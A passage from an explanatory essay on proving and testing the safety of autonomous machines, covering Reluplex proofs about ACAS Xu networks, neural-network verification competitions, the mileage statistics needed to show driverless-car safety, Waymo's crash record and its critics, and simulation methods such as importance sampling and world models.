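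Too much abstraction produces false alarms. If the engineer also merges "open" and "warning" into "not closed", the program reports the old crash again, although the real door can no longer cause it. Engineers commonly check each reported crash against the detailed model and restore only the detail needed to rule out the false ones. Choosing the right level of detail is harder for real robots. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (2021) warns that formal methods quickly become intractable unless engineers severely simplify the robot's surroundings, which can produce many false alarms and missed faults.

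*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits the proof instead. The door's maker proves that the door never closes on an occupied doorway and never closes without a warning. The robot's maker proves that the robot never enters during a warning. A crash would require the door to close on a robot already in the doorway or the robot to enter as the door closes, and together the guarantees rule out both. Neither maker needs the other's full model. If each component had a million states, the makers would search two million in total, compared with up to a trillion for the combined system.

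The makers have to watch for circular guarantees. If the robot sets off only after the door opens, and the door opens only after the robot sets off, both guarantees can hold while the robot waits forever.

Splitting a system this way also lets engineers choose a different method for each part. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a planetary rover with four components, each verified with the technique that suits it best. Assumptions and guarantees written in a common logical language connect the results.

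### Questions that no program can always answer

The door model jumps from one state to the next, but a real robot's position and battery charge vary continuously. Engineers call a machine that mixes continuous change with discrete decisions a *hybrid system*. The basic question about such a system is whether it can ever get from its starting state to a bad one, which is known as *reachability*.

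If every continuous quantity in a system is a clock running at the same steady rate, a program can always determine whether the system can reach a given state. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues proved in 1995 that adding a single quantity with two rates makes this problem undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly for every such system. A robot's battery charge is such a quantity if it drains at one rate while the robot drives and at another while it waits.

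The proof shows that a hybrid system can act as a computer. Exact timings can store whole numbers of any size, and the discrete decisions can increase and decrease those numbers, so the system can carry out any computation. A program that could always decide reachability could therefore tell whether any computer program will ever finish, which Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the construction needs infinitely precise timings, which no robot has, and engineers can still prove many particular systems safe. Their tools usually calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed time. If the region contains no bad state, the system is safe for that long. If it does contain one, the danger may be real or a false alarm.

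### ACAS Xu: proofs about a neural network

A neural network consists of weights rather than readable rules that a proof could work from. The best-known attempt to prove something about such networks concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

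Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a fault could lie between any two tested points.

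In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with both travelling at 960 feet per second or more.

The networks are hard to verify because each has 300 hidden neurons that set negative sums to zero, a rule known as ReLU. Once you know which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations that the simplex method, a standard technique, can solve. But each neuron can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

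A network with two hidden neurons shows how a proof can avoid most of the cases. Given an input *x*, one neuron computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the network outputs their sum. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

- **If *x* lies between 0 and 1,** then −*x* is never positive, so the other neuron is always off and the output is just *x*. The limits on the input settle the matter.
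- **If *x* lies between −1 and 1,** either neuron can reach 1, so simply adding their limits gives 2, which is too loose. Splitting the problem at zero solves it, because at most one neuron is on in each half.

Reluplex uses both ideas. It begins with values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem only at neurons it has repaired five times, and it keeps tightening the limits on the others. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while none of five general-purpose solvers solved more than three.

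The full properties took much longer. These are six of the ten:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on and close: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 7.8 hours |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 | 23 hours |
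| Other aircraft far enough away: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The two properties were false for different reasons. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the third row were acceptable because the networks were built to favour their previous advice. The requirement was wrong, but no proof about the networks could have shown that, so someone who understood the aircraft had to make the judgement.

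The proof of the head-on property shows that the network gives a sensible answer, but not that the aircraft survives. At the speeds it covers, two aircraft at the same height would meet in under a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees per second. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice prevents collisions. To prove that it does, engineers need to model how both aircraft move, which requires a hybrid system.

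### Bigger networks and smaller claims

Researchers now compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. ACAS Xu is still one of the sets, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

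But the questions about large networks are much narrower than those about ACAS Xu, where each property covers a whole range of encounters. For the 138-million-parameter network, which classifies photographs, each problem is to determine whether slight changes to some or all of the pixels in a single photograph can alter its label. Another set of problems checks a vision network for indoor robots against camera movements, some as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than the camera moves when a robot drives over a small bump.

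Obtaining even these narrow guarantees can reduce accuracy. Kaulen contributed image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. When the permitted change was 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, the best of them on one standard set of small pictures labelled 83.5 per cent correctly, but a leading tool could prove the correct label stable for only 66 per cent. At 8 steps, the figures fell to about 57 and 35 per cent. The tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on about 5 per cent of 60,000 questions across six such networks.

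Proving a property for every state of a controlled machine is feasible mainly for very small networks. The competition includes nine such control tasks, each with two to six state variables and networks of only a few thousand parameters.

The tools can also be wrong. When a tool reports that a property is false, the competition organisers can check the counterexample by running it through the network. They have no similarly simple check when a tool reports that a property holds. The rules therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one, and some problems contain deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. Rounding can also cause errors, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex reduced rounding errors but couldn't guarantee that they never affected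 a result.

### What AI-written proofs change

Theorem proving can give stronger guarantees than a search with a time limit, because a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. But writing the proof has traditionally taken a lot of work. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code, took about 20 person-years.

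AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs in mathematics, which could remove much of this labour. If nobody has to write such a proof by hand or read it before trusting it, length is no longer a serious obstacle.

Mathematical theorems are very different from control software. The closest example from the verification of autonomous machines is vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Vibecheck searches for proofs, but it is itself an AI-written program and could contain bugs like any other. It would be more reliable for the AI to produce a full proof of each property and for a small, independent program to check it. Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal in 2017.

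Making proofs easier to produce also leaves the problem of deciding what to prove. A mathematical conjecture is stated exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of "drives considerately". *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of American workshops, called the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found that engineers could not yet turn written safety standards into formal specifications that tools can check. AI may well help to draft such specifications, but a person still has to judge whether they express what people want. The 35 ACAS Xu failures show how easily a plausible requirement can fail to do that.

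### Worst cases for logic solvers

Automatic tools are also limited in speed. Many depend on SAT solvers. A standard form of the SAT problem, 3-SAT, asks whether a formula made of three-part conditions can be true.

Katz and colleagues showed how to translate any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU neural network and a property to verify. They used the translation to prove that verifying such properties is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other hard problems. Whether such a method exists is the open question of whether P equals NP.

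An NP-complete problem can still be manageable in practice. SAT solvers can solve very large industrial formulas because those formulas are rarely close to the worst case. Similarly, Reluplex never had to nest its splits anywhere near 300 deep to settle a property of the ACAS Xu networks.

Even a much faster solver would not reduce the number of states. Twenty robots at a door would still have ten billion combinations, and a program that lists them one by one would run no faster. Reachability for hybrid systems would also remain undecidable.

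### From the model to the street

The door proof depends on the robot reading the warning light correctly. If its camera mistakes the warning for a signal that the door is open, the robot can enter just as the door closes. This can happen even though the proof contains no error, because the model doesn't include this sensor failure.

An engineer can add the sensor error to the model and use *probabilistic model checking* to calculate how likely a bad state is. If the robot meets fifty warnings a day, the camera misreads one in a thousand, and the robot tries to enter after each misreading, it will drive into a closing door about once every twenty days. But engineers can only get the one-in-a-thousand figure by testing the camera. Proof therefore moves part of the testing from the whole system to the assumptions. This is often worthwhile, because testing a camera on thousands of warning lights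 is easier than waiting for a rare coincidence at the door.

Mathematical proof works less well when engineers don't know what to assume. Leahy and colleagues, a working group of the engineering association IEEE, write that formal verification of a complex machine usually applies to a model of it, and that nobody can model aspects of the surroundings they don't know about. They also describe the difficulty of combining proofs about different parts of the machine. To obey a rule that it must stop ten feet from any pedestrian, a vehicle has to detect a person in sensor signals, decide to stop and then brake. Each stage needs a different kind of description. Engineers may be able to verify each one separately, but joining the results into a claim about pedestrians is much harder.

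Some of the competition problems are attempts to relate camera images to the physical world. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They can then check the aircraft's behavior at positions on the taxiway without having to specify individual pixels. But the proof covers only views that the second network can generate, so it would not cover a puddle reflecting the sky if the network never generates one.

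The formal-methods community largely accepts these limits and recommends combining techniques. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a study of a robot arm that grasps space debris. The researchers wrote 20 formal requirements, proved some properties of the software in advance and used monitors to check others during operation. The monitors detected the faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. Trials on a physical test bed also showed that hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

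In one study, a robot handing table legs to a person was supposed to let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip were right. The study combined formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements behind the others. This seems the most convincing reply to the modelling problem, because a disagreement between methods can expose a bad assumption that no single method would reveal, though not one that all the methods share.

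It is still an open question how much confidence the combined evidence justifies. The workshop report asks whether a proof, a simulation and a field trial deserve different weights, whether the total confidence can be quantified, and whether all three concern the same property. For the delivery robot, for example, a proof might define "clear of traffic" by the 8-second rule, while observers at a street trial might count a crossing as clear if no driver had to brake.

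## How much driving, flying or simulation would show that a system is safe?

The calculation for the depot door depended on how often the camera misreads the warning light, a rate that no proof could supply. Engineers measure such rates by running the machine and counting its failures. But a safer machine fails less often, so they have to run it for longer before the count is useful.

### Testing without a failure

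Suppose the delivery robot's makers want to show that it wrongly pulls out in fewer than one of every 10,000 crossings. They run *n* crossings and see no failure. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of such a clean record would be very close to e^(−n/10,000). For 95 per cent confidence, they pick the *n* that brings this chance down to 5 per cent. For any failure rate λ, that gives

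e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

The robot therefore needs about 30,000 faultless crossings. If it fails once along the way, the requirement rises to 4.74/λ, or about 47,400 crossings.

The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that the robot is safe. A robot that fails once in 10,000 crossings would still pass one such test in twenty. The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test crossings resemble those in service, and that nobody changes the robot in the meantime.

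Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

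That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. To measure a fatality rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet has to record (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than people, they need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. The hundred cars would take about five centuries to drive that far. The same comparison for injuries takes 161 million miles, because injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles.

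These distances shrink if the cars are far safer than people. Makers could set a target of 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, and a fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the human one would have about an 87 per cent chance of meeting it. Even so, Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about deaths holds for any plausible test fleet: makers cannot drive enough miles before release to show that the cars are safe.

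### Aviation's billion hours

Civil aviation's usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

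Even if makers fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement, testing can still take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at ten inputs per second would take 340,000 years.

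Using redundancy to avoid such long tests would require showing that the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in a thousand hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can confirm independence at such low rates, because testers would have to wait for the joint failures. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran a million test cases on 27 versions of one program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

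Enough testing can be practical for a system that receives few inputs. If it gets one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But flight control software gets ten or more inputs a second, as does almost any machine that steers itself.

### Adding what engineers already know

The formula ignores everything engineers know before the first test, including proofs, design reviews and simulation results. *Bayesian inference* can take this knowledge into account. The assessor estimates how probable each failure rate is before testing, then updates those probabilities as results arrive. But nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible rate, and the answer can depend heavily on details of the initial estimate that the assessor chose for convenience.

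*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only a limited belief. It then finds the most pessimistic answer that any detailed belief consistent with that limited one would give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to autonomous vehicles.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate λ. She says nothing about the other 10 per cent. The most pessimistic belief she could hold puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly a tenth of λ, and the 10 per cent just above λ, where a bad car is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as people are 9 × e^(0.9λn). Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so

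n = ln(19/9)/(0.9λ) ≈ 76 million miles.

That is little more than a quarter of the 275 million. If she had been only 50 per cent sure, she would need 300 million miles, and if she had been 95 per cent sure, she would need none. Strong prior evidence can replace a great deal of driving, but the safety claim is then only as good as her reasons for being 95 per cent sure, and somebody has to examine those.

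A single death would also leave the assessor with no confidence in the car under the most pessimistic belief her statement allows. That belief gives the good cars a death rate of exactly zero, which a death rules out. To avoid this, she has to name the lowest death rate she finds believable, and it must be above zero. That is reasonable for a car, since other drivers will sometimes crash into even a perfect one.

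### Mileage after an update

Test results apply only to the version tested, so strictly speaking, a software update resets the robot's count of 30,000 crossings to zero. That seems wasteful when most of the software may be unchanged, but counting the old crossings in full seems reckless, because one changed line can introduce a new fault.

Moving a vehicle to new surroundings raises a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticises the common practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. Its method gives the earlier driving less weight and again takes the most pessimistic belief that fits. At a weight of 0.3, for instance, 100 million miles in Phoenix would count as 30 million in Boston. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but choosing the weight still requires a judgement about how similar the two cities are.

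### Waymo's 271 million miles

In 2016 Google's fleet had 55 test cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It drove more than 90 million of those miles in the first half of 2026, a distance that would have taken Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars over four years.

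| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that US law requires operators of driverless cars to file. The company bases its benchmark on police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

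It also counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, on both sides of the comparison. An average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by human mileage and comparing the result with the rate for a single fleet makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

The sample is easily large enough to compare injury rates. At the benchmark rates, people driving the same distance would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had about 3, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Some narrower comparisons are less certain. For example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which airbags deployed, compared with 13 expected at the benchmark rate, and that difference is not statistically significant.

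The sample is too small to compare deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, none of which appears to have been the Waymo's fault. Two of them happened in areas included in the comparison, San Francisco and Arizona. Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, so the cars could be far safer than human drivers or considerably worse. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has long studied driverless-car safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to find out.

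Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. At its 2026 pace, a release that stayed in use for a month would cover roughly 15 million miles. That is plenty for comparing injury crashes but far too little for comparing deaths. For serious injuries, it would be just about enough if the release had none, since 3/0.21 is about 14 million miles.

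The company responds that it assesses each release separately before launch and uses the crash record to check whether those assessments can be trusted. This is a fair argument for the company's methods, but it gives less assurance that any particular update is safe. The company has had to recall its software more than once.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries. Waymo's record now provides enough evidence about injuries, because its fleet is far larger than the hundred cars they assumed and the gap between its injury rate and that of human drivers is much wider than the 20 per cent in their example. This does not refute their conclusion, which was about what makers could show before release. Waymo collected almost all of these miles while carrying the public, after it had already decided that the cars were safe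 enough.

### Disputes about the human baseline

The most useful outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 one by one and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22 per cent of the 736 crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

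The injury figure agrees closely with Waymo's own. The results for individual cities vary more: 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Driverless crashes injure fewer people partly because many of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that nobody was inside the car in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among more severe crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies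 that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injuries did.

Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes, assuming that police records miss 32 per cent of human injury crashes, which raises the human rate by nearly half. As a crude estimate, removing this correction would lower the 82 per cent reduction to about 74 per cent. Also scaling up Waymo's injury rate as though every car were occupied, using Jang's ratio, would lower the reduction to about 59 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because people do leave some injuries unreported, but it is still large.

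Critics also object to the comparison because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that Waymo's results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The pattern of crashes is evidence against this. Emergency braking mostly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, yet Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes is in front-to-rear collisions, at 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent at intersections.

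*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

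Professional drivers would be a tougher standard. In July 2026, a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's taxis and ride-hail cars. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) explains that this finding rested on three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 crashes in New York. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's record as encouraging but still calls for a comparison with professional drivers. That comparison seems worth making, since a robotaxi mostly replaces a paid driver. Waymo says that no public data on professional drivers cover enough kinds of crash.

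The results don't extend to other conditions, whichever baseline is used. The five areas get hardly any snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. California has since barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a series of incidents, and the company has suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

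A simulator can run continuously on thousands of computers without endangering anyone. But if it copies ordinary traffic faithfully, it also copies the long stretches in which nothing happens. With *importance sampling*, the tester skips most of these stretches by making dangerous events much more frequent than they really are, and then corrects for this in the calculation.

Suppose the delivery robot gets hit only when its camera misses an approaching car and the driver fails to brake. Each failure happens independently once in 1,000 crossings, so the collision rate is one in a million. A plain simulation would need about 330 million crossings to estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 or 6 per cent.

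The tester now sets both probabilities to one half. About 250 of 1,000 simulated crossings end in a collision. Each of the two events happens 500 times too often, so each collision is counted as (1/500)² = 0.000004 of a collision. The estimate is 250 × 0.000004/1,000, which is again one in a million. These 1,000 crossings give the same precision as the earlier 330 million.

This worked because the tester already knew what causes a collision. If she guesses the cause wrongly, the method can be worse than plain simulation. For example, if she makes camera failures frequent but a slippery kerb causes most collisions, she may see none of those collisions in her thousand crossings and report a rate that is far too low.

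*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the causes instead. At each moment of a simulated run, a learning program chooses small disturbances, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's pace. It receives a reward when the run ends in failure and a penalty for every improbable disturbance. Over many runs, it converges on the most likely route to failure that it can find. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, and found sequences that led to near mid-air collisions.

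A search for failures can produce an example of one, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur. If the search finds nothing, a failure may still exist. It can also find crashes that no car could avoid, such as a pedestrian running into the car's side, so in 2019 Corso and colleagues changed the search's reward to favour crashes in which the car had behaved improperly.

Feng and colleagues combined learning with importance sampling in a 2023 study in *Nature*. They built a model of normal traffic from recordings of real drivers, then trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, worked poorly for this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical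 ones, a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They recorded how much more frequent each manoeuvre was than in normal traffic, so they could correct the final crash rate as in the example above.

Researchers tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan while feeding its software the positions of simulated vehicles. The method measured crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. A speed-up of 100,000 would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles to 88,000. But the crash rate it produces is the rate in the modelled traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than in the model, or in ways it does not include, that rate will be wrong.

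### Learned world models

Feng's simulation represented vehicles as positions and speeds, so it barely tested the car's cameras. Traditional simulators can draw street scenes, but artists and programmers have to build each scene, and a perception network may respond differently to a drawn pedestrian than to a real one. A *world model* is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will register next, given what the vehicle does. Engineers can start the model from a real scene, make the car brake later than it did, and get new images that match the changed path.

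In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images with matching data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it can produce scenes that the fleet has almost never recorded, such as a tornado. Testers can use these scenes to see how a car responds to a rare event, but not to estimate how often the event occurs, because a model can generate convincing tornadoes without generating them at the right frequency.

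In late 2025, Google DeepMind researchers used the video generator Veo as a world model to predict how well eight versions of a robot's control software would do on five tasks, then ran more than 1,600 trials with a real two-armed robot to check the predictions. The model was good at predicting which versions would do better than others. This helps engineers choose between two versions, but even with a correct ranking, the predicted success rates could all be higher or all be lower than the real ones.

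### Testing the simulator

Engineers usually validate a simulator's parts first. They compare simulated braking distances with measured ones, and simulated camera images with real photographs of the same scene. Then they repeat whole simulated encounters on a track and check whether the vehicle behaves the same way. For traffic models, they also check whether common events such as hard braking occur as often as on real roads.

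A simulator can pass all of these checks and still underestimate collisions. In the robot example, the camera misses one car in 1,000 and one driver in 1,000 fails to brake. Suppose half of each kind of failure happens in the 1 per cent of crossings where a low sun dazzles both camera and driver. In those crossings, each fails one time in 20, and they fail together one time in 400. The overall collision rate is about 25 in a million. A simulator that draws the two failures independently gets both individual rates right but gives a collision rate of one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 25.

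Simulators also produce failures that wouldn't happen on the road. A common method is to replay a recorded drive with new software in control. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car behind continues along its recorded path and rear-ends the test car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Making the simulated drivers react solves this, but if they are too courteous, they will avoid crashes that real drivers would have had.

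In its best-known simulation study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The study is good evidence about the mistakes that people make, but it could not reveal crashes that only a computer would cause, because every case began as a crash between human drivers.

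In 2020, Fremont and colleagues measured how often simulation and track tests disagree. They simulated a driverless car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated some of the safe and unsafe encounters on a track in California with a real car and a dummy. The track result matched for 62.5 per cent of the encounters that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe. The simulator was useful for choosing which cases to run on a track, but one in fifteen of its "safe" results was wrong, which is too many to rely on it alone.

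By the same 3/λ rule, testers need about 300 track trials that all agree with the simulator to show that fewer than 1 per cent of its "safe" results are wrong, and three million to show that fewer than one in a million are. Nobody will run that many, so any claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate from simulation depends on the assumption that a simulator accurate for common events is also accurate for rare ones.

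A company with a large fleet can partly test that assumption. Waymo could simulate its own 271 million miles and check whether the simulator predicts close to the 80 airbag crashes that occurred. The maker of a new drone has no such record, and neither company can check a simulator against situations nobody thought to include.

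## How do you test for surroundings that nobody can list in advance?

Makers can avoid some unforeseen situations by restricting where and when a machine works. The *operational design domain* is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate. For the delivery robot, it might be the pavements of one town, roads up to 9 metres wide, daylight and no snow. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain of a driverless taxi. Waymo asked a second state regulator, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve a new passenger safety plan to go with a larger domain that the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025.

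A narrow domain makes testing much easier. Ruling out snow reduces the twelve-factor street plan from 32 years of testing to 24. If the makers could limit every factor to two levels, testers could run all 4,096 remaining combinations in under three days.

But a domain describes general conditions, not everything that can happen in them. A dry street in daylight may contain a loose horse, a film crew or a burst water main.

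### Known and unknown hazards

Carmakers have a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. ISO 26262 deals with parts that break or malfunction. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a vehicle in which everything works as designed, but the design can't cope with the situation. Its authors divide scenarios into four groups. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
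|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Crossing in light rain, which testers have tried. They repeat the test after each update. | Low sun that dazzles the camera. The makers improve the camera or keep the robot indoors at that hour. |
| **Unknown** | Harmless situations nobody has thought of. Finding them adds some confidence. | Dangerous situations nobody has thought of. The makers search for them, then argue that the rest are rare enough to accept. |

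The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups. Makers can measure progress on the known hazards, but nobody can count the unknown ones directly.

Whether a situation counts as known also depends on how specifically it is described. The makers may have a safety rule for deep puddles but never have considered a puddle that hides an open drain.

### Surroundings that react

A scenario on a list usually fixes what other road users will do, such as a driver braking at 20 metres while a cyclist keeps going. But if the driver can speed up, hold her speed or brake at each of five moments, she has 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of actions. If the cyclist has the same choices, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations. Both will also react differently if a new version of the software makes the autonomous car edge out slightly earlier, so a list that suited the old version may miss the dangerous cases for the new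 one.

Testers can replace the fixed script with a rule, such as "the driver brakes if the robot enters her lane", and let simulated people respond to whatever the robot does. The rule is still a guess about how people behave, and they may change their behaviour once they get used to the robot. If teenagers discover that it always stops for anyone who steps in front of it, they may start doing so for fun. People might then step in front of the robot once in 10 crossings, when they did so only once in 1,000 during the trials.

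In 2018, Adam Millard-Ball used a game-theoretic model to suggest that pedestrians would cross more freely in front of driverless cars because they could count on the cars to give way. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Traffic recordings made before robotaxis arrived could not have included this tactic.

Police also respond to what a vehicle does. In November 2026, officers on a California freeway were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic when a Waymo car tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder until they blocked that too (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In another case, a Waymo car followed an officer's hand signals at an intersection, something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. To list this case in advance,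 a tester would have to think of the officer, the obstruction and the order of events.

### Why fixing surprises may not help

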